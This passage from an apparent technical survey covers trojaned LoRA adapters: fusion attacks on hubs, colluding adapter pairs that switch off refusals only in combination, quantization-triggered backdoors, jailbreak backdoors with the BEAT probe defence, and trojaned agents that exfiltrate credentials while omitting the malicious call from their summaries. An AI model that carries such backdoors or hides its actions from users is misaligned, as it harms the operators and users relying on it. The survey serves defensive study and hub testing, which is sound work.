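Chen and colleagues say that CBA cuts false activation by 50–70% compared with other attacks. Much of that reduction seems to come from blending, which several of those attacks don't use. A simple weighted average of the clean and trojaned adapters is a closer comparison, because it leaves out only the step that estimates which numbers matter. Adding that step lowered false activation by 15–43%, with nearly the same attack success. The rate fell from 9.5% to 6.8% for the safety judge, from 41.6% to 34.5% for the chatbot, from 31.9% to 18.2% for the tool that hides personal details and from 39.9% to 33.8% for the medical adviser.

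They also tried a version of FUSION on the first four adapters, and the trigger worked only 21–64% of the time. Simple averages with a low share of trojan weights were similarly weak, and raising the share increased both attack success and false activation. FUSION's poor results here may therefore reflect how strongly the researchers mixed in the trojan. Dong and colleagues reported 80–100%, a gap that is hard to explain unless success depends heavily on the adapters, the trigger and how each team carried out the method.

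### What cheap reuse means for a hub

Fusion reduces the data and computing needed to trojan many adapters. To trojan 100 adapters by mixed training, an attacker needs data for each skill and 100 training runs. With a reusable trojan, they train once for each base model, and adding the trojan to the 100 adapters takes very little computing. CBA falls between the two, since it generates data and trains a new trojan for every target.

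The hub's existing defences have more files to cover and are no harder to evade. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *LoRA-Patch* that standard tests of usefulness are a poor way to find the trojaned ones. Withdrawing one bad upload wouldn't remove the others, and a blocklist of file fingerprints wouldn't find them, because adding the same trojan to different adapters produces different files.

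An attacker who makes more trojaned copies of adapters won't necessarily reach more victims. A copy offers no new skill and usually performs about as well as the original or slightly worse, and the original is still free to download. The attacker has to make the copy easier to find than the original or present it as an improvement. That may not be difficult because, as Lelle points out, users can't independently verify who made an adapter or how.

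The attack may also be less portable than the best results suggest. Li and colleagues compared attacks on fine-tuned models and found that effectiveness varied greatly between models, and that some attacks that worked on older models no longer worked on newer ones. The gap between Llama and Mistral in *LoRATK* fits that pattern. However, an attacker can test each combination before uploading it and discard the failures.

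Reuse also leaves evidence that a hub could look for. If an attacker simply adds a trojan to a public adapter, subtracting the original update from the copy's update recovers the trojan:

$$\Delta W_{\text{copy}} - \Delta W_{\text{original}} = \Delta W_{\text{trojan}}$$

If the trojan changes only feed-forward matrices, the copy's attention updates still match the original's. A hub that stores both files could search for such matches, then check whether copies of unrelated adapters differ from their originals in the same way. A single match would only be a reason to look closer, because an honest developer who builds on someone else's adapter could also produce one. The same difference in dozens of adapters with unrelated skills would be much harder to explain innocently. An attacker could disguise the copies by changing them further, but that would take extra work for each file and might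 weaken the skill or the trojan.

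## Harm that appears only in combination or after a change of deployment

Two adapters can each leave a model's refusals intact when used alone but make it comply with harmful requests when loaded together. Ding (2026) demonstrated this on three open models in *Colluding LoRA*. On Llama3-8B, harmful requests succeeded less than 2% of the time with either adapter alone and 60.5% with both. The prompt needs no trigger because combining the adapters is enough to trigger the behavior.

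### Why people load several adapters

Someone who wants one model to write database queries and answer customers' questions may not find a single adapter for both jobs. Predibase's *Merging Adapters* documentation for the serving program LoRAX recommends combining adapters when a model has to handle several types of task without the user saying which type they want. LoRAX can merge adapters separately for each request.

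If a server applies only one adapter to each request, as SGLang's *LoRA Serving* page describes, the adapters can't interact. The risk of combined harm arises when the software adds updates from several adapters to the same model for the same request.

Adapters that each pass a safety test alone can be unsafe together, so those results don't justify approving every mixture of them. The adapters' updates add within each weight matrix, but whether the model refuses depends on whether refusal scores higher than compliance. Suppose a base model favours refusing a harmful request by 5 points, and each of two adapters lowers that lead by 3. With either adapter alone, the lead is 2 and the model refuses. With both, it is −1 and the model complies. Testing each adapter alone and recording only whether the model refused would miss both reductions.

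Merging benign adapters can also weaken a model's ordinary skills. When Aharon and colleagues merged four at full strength, the model solved 44.5% of 164 programming problems, compared with 62.8% for the base model. At half strength, it solved 56.1%. Some of the adapters lowered scores on their own, so merging may not account for the whole loss.

Refusals can weaken in the same way without an attacker. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging can dilute safety behaviour and recommends reporting the worst result as well as the average. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a harmless maths skill into several models and found that the effect depended on the base model. Merging raised the share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with from 48% to more than 50%. The rate fell on Qwen2.5-7B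 and Llama-3.1-8B, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of the fall to how their judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

### What Colluding LoRA measured

For each of three models, Ding trained one adapter for Shakespearean style and another for maths. Ding then sent harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to each model with no adapter, with each adapter alone and with both. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

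| Model | Requests | No adapter | Style alone | Maths alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | AdvBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.1 |
| Llama3-8B | AdvBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | HarmBench | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 11.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 68.6 |
| Llama3-8B | HarmBench | 5.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 60.5 |

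The HarmBench rows are better evidence than the AdvBench rows. Ding trained the adapters on other AdvBench requests, so the AdvBench test measures behaviour on requests similar to the training data. The AdvBench percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 56 requests. If the set was that small, zero harmful answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

A second judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, gave higher figures for the pairs on HarmBench, between 90% and 95%, but it also classed 25–32% of the base models' answers as unsafe. Ma and colleagues checked both judges against 100 responses they had labelled by hand, and HarmBench's classifier agreed with those labels much more closely. The lower figures in the table are therefore probably more accurate, and they still show a very large change.

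An inspector who tested the adapters separately would have had little reason to reject them. With either adapter or both, the models refused at most 3.4% of ordinary requests, and their scores on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within 1.3 points of the base model's. Llama3-8B was safer on HarmBench with either adapter alone than with no adapter.

The evidence that the adapters had their advertised skills is weaker. Ding measured how well Llama3-8B predicted text from each adapter's subject, and the predictions improved considerably. The improvement is a sign of learning, but it doesn't show that the maths adapter helped the model solve more problems.

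Ding also checked whether merging any two adapters would have the same effect. The control was an unrelated coding adapter on Llama3-8B.

| Adapters loaded on Llama3-8B | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Coding | 16.0% |
| Coding and style | 16.4% |
| Coding and maths | 4.3% |
| Style and maths | 60.5% |

In this comparison, the collapse in refusals depended on the particular pair of adapters, but testing one unrelated adapter on one model can't establish how often combinations made without malicious intent cause harm. The coding adapter was not built to be malicious, yet it nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers. A hub that tested each of the three adapters alone would have ranked it the least safe.

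Splitting the behaviour across more adapters made each one look slightly safer:

| Adapters in the set | Average harmful answers, each alone | Harmful answers, all together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 65.1% |

Going from one adapter to two produced nearly all the concealment. A larger set is also harder to use in an attack, since a user has to load every adapter in it. Ding concludes that two or three adapters would suit an attacker best. The table doesn't cover incomplete sets, such as two adapters out of three, so it doesn't show whether testing pairs would expose a larger set.

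The effect may also depend on the strength at which people merge the adapters. Ding expects it to survive small changes in strength, but bases this on a map of the model's training loss rather than a count of harmful answers. Many users would merge at reduced strength because that preserves skills better, and the attack might be weaker for them.

*LoRango* (2026) found the same effect in image generators. Matched pairs of adapters produced the attacker's chosen change in 97.9–98.7% of images, compared with 2.8–4.6% for either adapter alone.

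The likely victim of a colluding pair is someone who relies on the model to refuse, such as a company that runs a public chatbot. A person who wants a model without refusals does not need a hidden attack, since openly uncensored adapters already exist. The attacker also has to get both adapters onto the same model. Ding suggests that the attacker could present them as complementary tools or recommend the combination on their description pages.

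### How many combinations a hub would have to test

A hub with $N$ adapters for one base model has this many pairs:

$$\binom{N}{2} = \frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

Among 1,000 adapters, there are 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2) and 166,167,000 possible sets of three. A pool of 1,000 is realistic, since Liu, Je and colleagues found over 1,000 fine-tuned variants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Hugging Face.

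Suppose one test takes five minutes on one graphics processor. The table assumes that the hub has 100 of them.

| What the hub tests | Number of tests | Time with 100 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Each adapter alone | 1,000 | 50 minutes |
| Every pair | 499,500 | 17 days |
| Every set of three | 166,167,000 | 16 years |

Ding calls exhaustive testing intractable for a hub with 10,000 adapters. That is true of testing sets of every size, but with enough money a hub could test every pair for one popular base model. It would then have to keep testing as publishers upload new adapters and new versions of old ones. The 1,001st adapter alone creates 1,000 new pairs, which would take one processor about three and a half days to test.

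Removing a useless adapter also eliminates every pair that contains it. If a hub drops 100 of its 1,000 adapters, that leaves 404,550 pairs, 19% fewer than before. The two checks that Aharon and colleagues propose could identify some adapters to remove, but not a colluding adapter made for the right base model.

A hub could also test suspicious pairs first. A user who picked two of the 1,000 adapters at random would have one chance in 499,500 of choosing a particular pair, so an attacker has to steer people towards it. Steering leaves evidence the hub can search for, such as description pages that recommend each other or adapters that people often download together. An attacker could use separate accounts to hide a common publisher, and a recommendation on an outside forum would be harder to find, but the hub could still see the joint downloads.

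Testing adapters in groups might save more work. In *LoRango*, matched pairs still worked at least 87% of the time with four unrelated adapters also loaded. If language models behaved the same way, a test with six adapters loaded would cover 15 pairs, and the hub would need at least 33,300 tests instead of 499,500. Nobody has shown that this works for refusals. Six benign adapters might also damage a model enough to cause false alarms, so the hub would have to retest smaller groups after each bad result.

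### Testing the combination a user loads

Testing is much easier for the user than for the hub, because the user only needs to test the combination they intend to run. For someone who has chosen three adapters, that is one combination instead of 166 million. A company whose software merges adapters for each request could keep a list of tested combinations and refuse to load any others.

Colluding LoRA would be easy to catch this way. Out of 50 requests like those in HarmBench, we would expect about 30 harmful answers from Llama3-8B with the colluding pair, 8 with the honest coding adapter and 3 with no adapter. The tester doesn't have to guess a trigger, because the pair weakens refusals for harmful requests generally. The tester needs the base model's result for comparison, since a few harmful answers are normal.

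The same test would miss a trojan that needs both a particular combination of adapters and a trigger in the prompt, because a user who had loaded the right adapters would still have to find the trigger. Ding cites earlier attacks of this kind, which split the hidden behaviour across several components.

Testing with only plain requests can also make a combination look safer than it is. Ma and colleagues tested merged models with fixed harmful requests and then with six public jailbreak templates (wordings designed to get round refusals). With a harmless maths skill merged in, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both looked fairly safe on the fixed requests. The templates succeeded on 66–76% of requests to the merged Qwen models but only 22–24% for the merged Llama models. They found that this weakness often came from the base model rather than from merging. Testers should therefore try the same attacks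 on the base model before blaming the adapters.

### When the base model is quantized

Many people save memory by running a quantized copy of the base model, in which each weight is rounded to one of a small set of values. A simple 4-bit scheme allows 16 values for each group of weights. If they are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. Storing Llama-2-7B at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks it from 14 GB to a little over 3.5 GB. The rounding errors are small, but they affect nearly every weight and can change some of the model's answers.

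Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that an adapter can look clean at full precision (with the original, unrounded weights) but misbehave once the user quantizes the base model. Testers therefore have to use the same quantization method and settings as the finished application, and repeat the test if those change.

Testing also has to account for how the user attaches the adapter. Merging it into the base model and then quantizing the result rounds the adapter's changes too, so the final model differs from a quantized base model with a separate adapter.

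Li, Zhu and colleagues propose auditing an adapted model by asking it the same questions before and after quantization and counting the answers that change from acceptable to unacceptable. The tester groups the questions by their correct answer, so that the overall average doesn't hide a failure confined to one group. They tested the audit on three adapters, for content moderation, financial sentiment and choosing software functions, with five quantization methods. It rejected the malicious versions in 99–100% of trials and the honest versions in at most 4%.

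These results are good, but the audit had to tolerate large changes because quantization can also damage a benign adapter. The benign finance adapter's score fell from about 96 to 79 under two of the five quantization methods, so a strict limit would reject some benign adapters. For the finance and function-choosing adapters, the audit rejected a model only if more than half of the answers in some group became unacceptable. A limit this loose is more likely to miss a small change than a large one.

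## Adapters that switch off a chat model's refusals

A trojaned adapter can leave a chat model refusing harmful requests as usual until a trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers call this a jailbreak backdoor. A plain safety test would miss a jailbreak backdoor that works as intended, though it would expose Ding's colluding pairs, because they weaken refusals for every user.

In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues merged useful adapters with trojan adapters that switch off refusals. With the merged adapters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse an average of 96–98% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The paper does not report the rate for the same requests without the trigger, so it is unclear how much the trigger contributed.

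### One trigger for any harmful request

Many trojans have a fixed goal, such as inserting a link or recommending a brand. In a jailbreak backdoor, the trigger changes whether the model answers, and what it then writes depends on the request. Some older detection methods search for inputs that produce one suspicious output, so a defender can't use them against this kind of backdoor.

Let $h_1$ be the share of harmful requests that the model answers when they contain the backdoor's trigger, and $h_0$ the share it answers when the same requests lack the trigger. A hidden backdoor needs a high $h_1$ and an $h_0$ close to that of a clean adapter. If both are high, the adapter is unsafe even without the trigger, and anyone who tests it on harmful requests can find out.

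The idea predates most research on trojaned adapters. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as an annotator for a model developer. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to train the chat model. The attacker writes harmful requests that contain a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

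Mislabelling 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the finished chat model required mislabelling about 5% of the dataset, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, which is a lot for one dishonest annotator to mislabel.

Someone who publishes an adapter has an easier job because they control all of its training. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) built jailbreak backdoors into two Llama-2 chat models with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that keeps the base model quantized during training. They also attacked GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Their best backdoors with short triggers worked on more than 90% of AdvBench requests when the trigger was added. The training data included refusals of harmful requests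 without the trigger, and Cao et al. report that the models still passed a safety evaluation.

### Why an attacker would hide it

Anyone can easily remove an open model's refusals by fine-tuning it, so a hidden backdoor may seem to add little. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the smaller Llama-2 chat model answered none of 300 harmful AdvBench requests before it was fine-tuned on harmful examples, and 96.7% of them afterward.

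The same experiment shows the drawback of removing refusals openly. A model that answers 96.7% of harmful requests fails the first safety test, so a company that runs a public chatbot would reject it. A little more training on refusals and ordinary conversation also reversed the change, and the model again answered none of the 300 requests. A hidden backdoor could reach operators who would never knowingly install an uncensored adapter.

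The most exposed party is therefore an operator who has tested a model and serves it to other people. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a model, waits for someone to build an application on it, and then sends triggered requests through that application. The operator is responsible for the application's output, while the attacker can stay anonymous. An attacker could plausibly use this to embarrass a company or get it into legal trouble, but that is a narrower motive than selling a product or stealing data.

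Yi and colleagues argue that jailbreak backdoors threaten such services more than conventional trojans do, because they say a conventional trojan harms at most the person who triggers it. This understates the harm from conventional trojans, since Lelle's trojaned filter would expose a whole application and a medical trojan could mislead patients who don't know about the trigger.

Ordinary users could also set off a jailbreak backdoor by accident if its trigger is a common phrase or topic. They would have to make a harmful request at the same time, so accidents should be rarer than with a trojan that changes ordinary answers. The worrying cases involve people in distress, and Liu and colleagues are concerned about role-play adapters, whose users may confide in a character about suicidal thoughts.

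A trojaned adapter can change the reasoning that some models display before an answer as well as the answer itself, so an operator can't rely on that reasoning to reveal the trojan. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such adapters in *Unreal Thinking*. They warn that copies of an adapter can keep circulating after a hub removes the original.

### Jailbreak results after merging

Liu and colleagues took their jailbreak training data from *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences on language models. The table compares their jailbreak trojan with their insult and refusal trojans after merging with the commonsense-reasoning adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the latter two, it uses the versions trained on varied responses.

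| Hidden behaviour | Merging method | Commonsense score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | Plain merging | 85.98 | 97.98% |
| Complies with harmful requests | FUSION | 85.47 | 96.16% |
| Insults the user | Plain merging | 81.80 | 27.55% |
| Insults the user | FUSION | 85.78 | 86.95% |
| Refuses to help | Plain merging | 84.52 | 41.45% |
| Refuses to help | FUSION | 76.00 | 91.90% |

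The adapters with the jailbreak trojan scored close to the clean adapters' average of 87.53, so they kept most of their advertised skill. The difference between the two jailbreak success rates means little. The detailed results are consistent with a test set of 99 requests, in which case each request would change an adapter's rate by about one percentage point.

Plain merging left the jailbreak trojan almost intact but badly weakened the other two. Liu and colleagues suspect that varied training responses help a trojan survive merging, and the jailbreak data was varied from the start. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the other two trojans remained much weaker even after the researchers varied the training responses for them.

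One alternative explanation is that chat models normally answer questions, so even a weakened trojan can push one towards complying. Another is that the adapter weakened refusals in general and the trigger caused only part of the compliance.

Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) likewise defines a successful jailbreak as a non-refusal. A garbled or useless answer to a harmful request therefore counts as a success, which adds some uncertainty to the results.

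Phrase lists can also count a compliant answer as a refusal. The list Yi and colleagues used in some of their tests includes "never", "illegal" and "is not", any of which could appear in an answer that fully complies. Cao and colleagues instead had GPT-4 judge whether the model had complied, which avoids both problems if GPT-4 judges correctly.

### How much the trigger contributes

The trigger's contribution is $h_1 - h_0$, measured on the same requests. The invented figures below show why $h_1$ alone isn't enough.

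| Adapter | Answered without trigger ($h_0$) | Answered with trigger ($h_1$) | Trigger's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Honest | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| Trojaned, hidden | 16% | 97% | 81 points |
| Trojaned, obvious | 80% | 97% | 17 points |

Both trojaned adapters have an attack success rate of 97%. An operator who tried 20 harmful requests without the trigger would get about 16 answers from the obvious one and about three each from the hidden one and the honest adapter.

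The honest adapter in the table is less safe than the base model because ordinary fine-tuning can erode refusals, as it did with the honest coding adapter in Ding's tests. *SaLoRA* (2025), which proposes a version of LoRA that protects refusals, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests with a jailbreak suffix. Standard LoRA made the model clearly less safe, while the protected version kept it about as safe as the original.

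Training a model to comply with harmful requests should erode refusals much more. Cao and colleagues' openly uncensored models answered harmful requests that were absent from their training data, so compliance spreads easily. To keep compliance tied to the trigger, they had to teach the model to refuse when the trigger was missing. Liu and colleagues describe their jailbreak set as 500 examples aimed at compliance and don't mention training the model to refuse without the trigger.

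The researchers tested whether an incomplete trigger could activate a trojan. Incomplete triggers produced insults 4.2% of the time and refusals to help 3.6% of the time. The researchers don't report this test for the jailbreak trojan. The low rates suggest that a merged trojan can still depend on its full trigger, but testing with ordinary questions can't show whether a model has become more willing to answer harmful ones.

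The *LoRATK* results therefore don't show whether a routine safety test would have caught the merged adapters. That would also depend on the base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 already complied with 48% of the requests that Ma and colleagues used, so a trigger could raise its compliance rate by at most 52 percentage points.

Adding a safety adapter doesn't reliably restore refusals. When Liu and colleagues merged one into trojaned medical adapters, average attack success over the three hidden behaviours fell from 99.57% to 90.55%. For coding adapters, it fell only from 99.60% to 98.46%. They say most of the improvement was on the insult trojan, with a much weaker effect on the jailbreak trojan.

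### Testing each prompt with a known harmful request

*BackdoorLLM* tested seven defence strategies in 2024 and found them largely ineffective, particularly against jailbreak backdoors. Yi and colleagues then proposed BEAT, a defence that checks each incoming prompt by joining it to a probe, a harmful request that the model is known to refuse. If the prompt contains the trigger, the model should stop refusing the probe. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have access to the model's weights.

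1. The operator collects several harmful requests, samples ten replies to each, and chooses as the probe the request with the most consistent replies. High consistency usually means that the model refuses every time.
2. The operator stores the openings of the ten replies to the probe. About ten words are enough, since a refusal normally comes at the start.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the software joins it to the probe and samples the openings of ten new replies.
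4. A small language model converts all the openings into vectors that represent their meaning. The software measures how far the new set has moved from the stored set and flags the prompt if the distance exceeds a limit.

With equal numbers of replies in both sets, the distance is the average difference under the best possible pairing:

$$D = \min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(Y_i,\, Y'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

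Here $Y_i$ are the stored replies, $Y'_i$ are the new ones, $K$ is 10, $d$ is the difference in meaning between two replies, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing them. Suppose two refusals differ by 0.1, and a refusal differs from a compliant answer by 0.9. If all ten replies to an ordinary prompt are still refusals, $D$ is 0.1. If a triggered prompt turns eight of them into compliant answers, $D$ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74.

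The probe has to be a harmful request because the trigger changes little about how the model answers harmless ones. The model also has to refuse the probe reliably. If an adapter weakens refusals in general, the trigger makes less difference and the signal is smaller, but an ordinary safety test would then be more likely to expose the adapter.

### Detection rates, false alarms and cost

Yi and colleagues put backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and GPT-3.5-turbo, using three kinds of trigger. They also used five trojaned Llama-2-7B models from a contest to find jailbreak backdoors, described in *Competition Report* (2024). At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught every triggered request in all 28 main tests. Each of the three older methods caught none in at least one test, probably because they rely on assumptions about the trigger, such as that it makes the text read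 oddly.

Those tests set the limit using prompts whose status the researchers already knew. An operator would have to set it with ordinary prompts alone, for example at a level that 95% of them stay below. These are the results with that rule, on triggered requests from two collections:

| Model | Caught (AdvBench) | False alarms | Caught (MaliciousInstruct) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
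| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 100% | 8% | 99% | 7% |

A false alarm rate of 5% is high for a busy service. If 10 of 10,000 daily prompts contain the trigger, BEAT would flag those 10 and about 500 others, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. An operator who blocked every flagged prompt would reject one legitimate prompt in 20. In one set of tests on Llama, averaging the results of five probes separated triggered from untriggered prompts perfectly. This might allow a stricter limit on false alarms, but each extra probe adds computation.

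With one probe, the check took about 0.9 seconds per prompt on Llama. It stays fairly fast because the model writes only the first few words of each reply and can produce all ten replies at once.

BEAT also flags ordinary jailbreak prompts, which can make a model without a trojan stop refusing, so a flagged prompt doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. On Vicuna-7B, it caught between 55% and 96% of jailbreak prompts, depending on the type of attack. Someone investigating an adapter could run the same check on the base model alone. If the prompt changes the base model's replies too, it is probably a jailbreak. If it changes the replies only when the adapter is attached, the adapter is suspect and the prompt may contain its trigger.

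### How long the results hold

The operator has to keep the probe secret and change it from time to time, because BEAT did worse than chance against an attacker who knew the probe. BEAT did much better in most of Yi and colleagues' other tests with attackers who knew how the method worked.

Newer backdoors are designed to survive such defences. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, report one that still worked against all seven defences they tested, apparently including BEAT. They trained it with LoRA on eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average success rate is listed as 93.9% in the abstract but 96.5% in the introduction.

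BEAT's perfect detection rate therefore applies only to the backdoors it was tested on, and may not hold for later ones. Claims that an attack will last need the same caution. Cao and colleagues called their backdoor persistent because it survived further safety training in their experiments. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, a defence cut its success rate from 97.1% to 14.4%. Zhang and colleagues' own attack has so far been tested only against older defences.

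## Adapters that steer tool-using agents

A language model connected to tools can run commands, send emails and buy things, so a trojaned adapter can cause harm that never appears in the conversation. In most of the strongest attacks published since 2024, the trigger made these models take the attacker's chosen action more than 80% of the time. The best-tested defence checks each action before it happens. In one experiment it caught every malicious action, but these were all the same command placed in different conversations.

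### From written text to an executed action

An agent is a language model combined with a program, often called a harness, that carries out the actions the model requests. Dong and colleagues used LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. An action in LangChain takes four steps:

1. The framework inserts the user's request into a prompt template, a fixed text that describes the available tools and how to call them.
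2. The model writes its output. If it needs a tool, the output includes the tool's name and an input, such as a command for the terminal.
3. A parser, which is an ordinary program, finds the name and the input in the output.
4. The framework runs the tool and gives the result to the model, which can then call another tool or answer the user.

In newer harnesses, the model produces a structured tool call with a separate field for each input, and the harness checks that the fields are valid. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kerkoporta* that a malicious call can also pass this check. The check covers only the form of a call, and a command that deletes a folder is as well formed as one that lists its contents.

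An agent's permissions determine what its tool calls can do. Harnesses often run these calls with the user's privileges, so an agent that can read the user's files and reach the internet can also send those files to a stranger.

A trojan that steers tool calls is more valuable to an attacker than one that only produces bad text, because a tool call takes effect immediately and may be impossible to undo, whereas false text does harm only if somebody acts on it. Users also may not be watching. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes people who review every call at first, then switch to automatic approval once the agent has worked well for a while and read only its summaries.

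An agent also gives the attacker more places to plant the trigger, because it finds and reads web pages, files and search results on its own.

### The first trojaned adapters for agents

Dong and colleagues built two agents on the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, because smaller versions could fail to use tools correctly. In the first, the trigger was a common request to install a program, and the hidden behaviour was to download and run a script. In place of malware, the researchers used a harmless script that prints a greeting.

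Real users wouldn't repeat the trigger request exactly, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 rephrase it in 100 ways. They also collected 100 unrelated commands. They compared plain poisoning with FUSION, which adds an over-trained trojan to an existing adapter, and tried three amounts of poisoned data for each method.

| Method | Poisoned data | Output contained the attacker's command | Output could be executed |
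|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoning | Least | 77% | 52% |
| Plain poisoning | Middle | 70% | 64% |
| Plain poisoning | Most | 34% | 30% |
| FUSION | Least | 50% | 28% |
| FUSION | Middle | 55% | 23% |
| FUSION | Most | 99% | 86% |

The last two columns differ because some outputs contained the right command in a form the agent couldn't execute. A parser may reject slightly garbled output that a person could understand in a chat, so strict formats stop some attacks by accident.

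FUSION's best result, 86%, is well above the 64% for plain poisoning, but its other two results are lower than all three plain-poisoning results. An attacker would publish only the best version, so 86% is a reasonable measure of the danger but a poor measure of how reliably the method works.

The attacker's command appeared in none of the responses to 100 unrelated requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Dong and colleagues didn't measure how often the agent completed those requests correctly, so these results can't show whether the trojan made it a worse assistant.

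The second agent could send email from the user's Gmail account, and its hidden behaviour was to email a chosen person a link to a fake website. With plain poisoning, the link appeared in 45% and 63% of outputs at the two lower amounts of poisoned data, but the attack failed at the highest amount, and FUSION failed at all three.

Dong and colleagues suspect that the email tool's longer prompt template was responsible. The trigger is a smaller part of a longer prompt, so many more words can interfere with its association with the attacker's content. FUSION relies on making that association very strong. The researchers also suggest that longer prompts make training less stable.

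They didn't test this explanation by running the same attack with a shorter template. The email task also required a more complicated output, with a recipient, message and link in the right places, and that alone could have caused the failure. Later trojans worked in coding agents that handle much longer prompts, so a long template is not a dependable defence.

### Triggers in web pages, dates and files

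In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) put trojans into agents that manage an operating system, navigate websites or shop online. They trained the models with two variants of LoRA. The trigger for the operating-system agent was a phrase in the request. The web agent's trigger was a hidden button on a page and the shopping agent's was a particular product, so the attacker could activate these two without access to the conversation.

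The test sets seem to have been small. All the success rates for the operating-system agent are multiples of 5%, which would fit a set of 20 tasks.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied assistants that store details about the user and can search the web. When a question contained certain topic words, the trojaned model looked up the stored details and sent them to the attacker in a request disguised as a search. Zhang and Pei trained all of each model's weights, so their results don't show whether an adapter can hold the same trojan.

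Pallakonda and colleagues used LoRA to backdoor agents that run terminal commands for software engineers. The trigger was the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness gives the model. Once the date reached a chosen year, the model added a call that uploaded the user's credentials.

Syros and colleagues used LoRA to implant trojans in coding agents, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, to restore lost coding skill. The trigger was text in a file or a file name that the agent came across while working. The hidden actions deleted the user's work, leaked the user's commands or gave the attacker remote access.

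| Agents | Base models | Weights trained | Trigger | Attack success | False activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system, web and shopping (2024) | ChatGLM3-6B, AgentLM-7B and 13B | LoRA variants | Phrase in the request or item on a web page | 85–100% | 0% |
| Assistants with stored personal details (2026) | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, gpt-oss-20b | All weights | Topic words in a question | 94–99% | 0.1–1.2% |
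| Terminal assistants (2026) | Qwen3-4B and 8B | LoRA | Date in the system prompt | 99.6–99.9% | 0–0.6% |
| Coding agents (2026) | Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | LoRA, then reinforcement learning | Text in a file or file name | 84–95% | 0–5% |

The low false activation rates for the assistants with stored details were measured on general-purpose questions. Someone who works in the targeted field would use the topic words often, as the attacker intends.

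The figures for the coding agents were measured on unfamiliar code repositories, before reinforcement learning, with the larger of two amounts of poisoned data. With half as much poisoned data, attack success fell to 33–63% on unfamiliar repositories but stayed above 85% on tasks like those used in training. Testing only on familiar tasks would therefore have overstated how well the trojans trained on less poisoned data work on unfamiliar ones.

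These results are also relevant to whether a trojan that calls a tool needs more poisoned data than one that changes a label. Lelle needed 23 examples for a message-labelling adapter, while Pallakonda and colleagues needed hundreds. But *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports 97.13% attack success from 100 poisoned examples when all the weights were trained, so there is no single threshold for agents.

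### What a user would notice

When the trojan activated, the terminal assistants in *SilentCall* made the correct call along with the malicious one in 95–97% of cases. Under the standard settings, none of their replies mentioned the malicious call. When the researchers showed the unmodified base model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The trojaned models had learned to leave the upload out because no reply in their training data mentioned it, so an agent's summary is poor evidence of what the agent did.

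Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the trojans either. Across 18 tests, the trojaned versions of Qwen3-8B scored within one point of the base model on average. The trojaned versions of Qwen3-4B scored about six points below their base model, but a clean version with the same kind of fine-tuning lost seven, so the drop was not a sign of a trojan.

Users had a slightly better chance of noticing the trojan in the coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that involves fixing real software bugs, implanting the trojan lowered the smaller model's score from 42.9% to 38.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 40.9%. The larger model fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and scored 47.3% after reinforcement learning. Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the loss, but for the larger model this is true only if they exclude runs that hit the time limit, which a user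 would count as failures.

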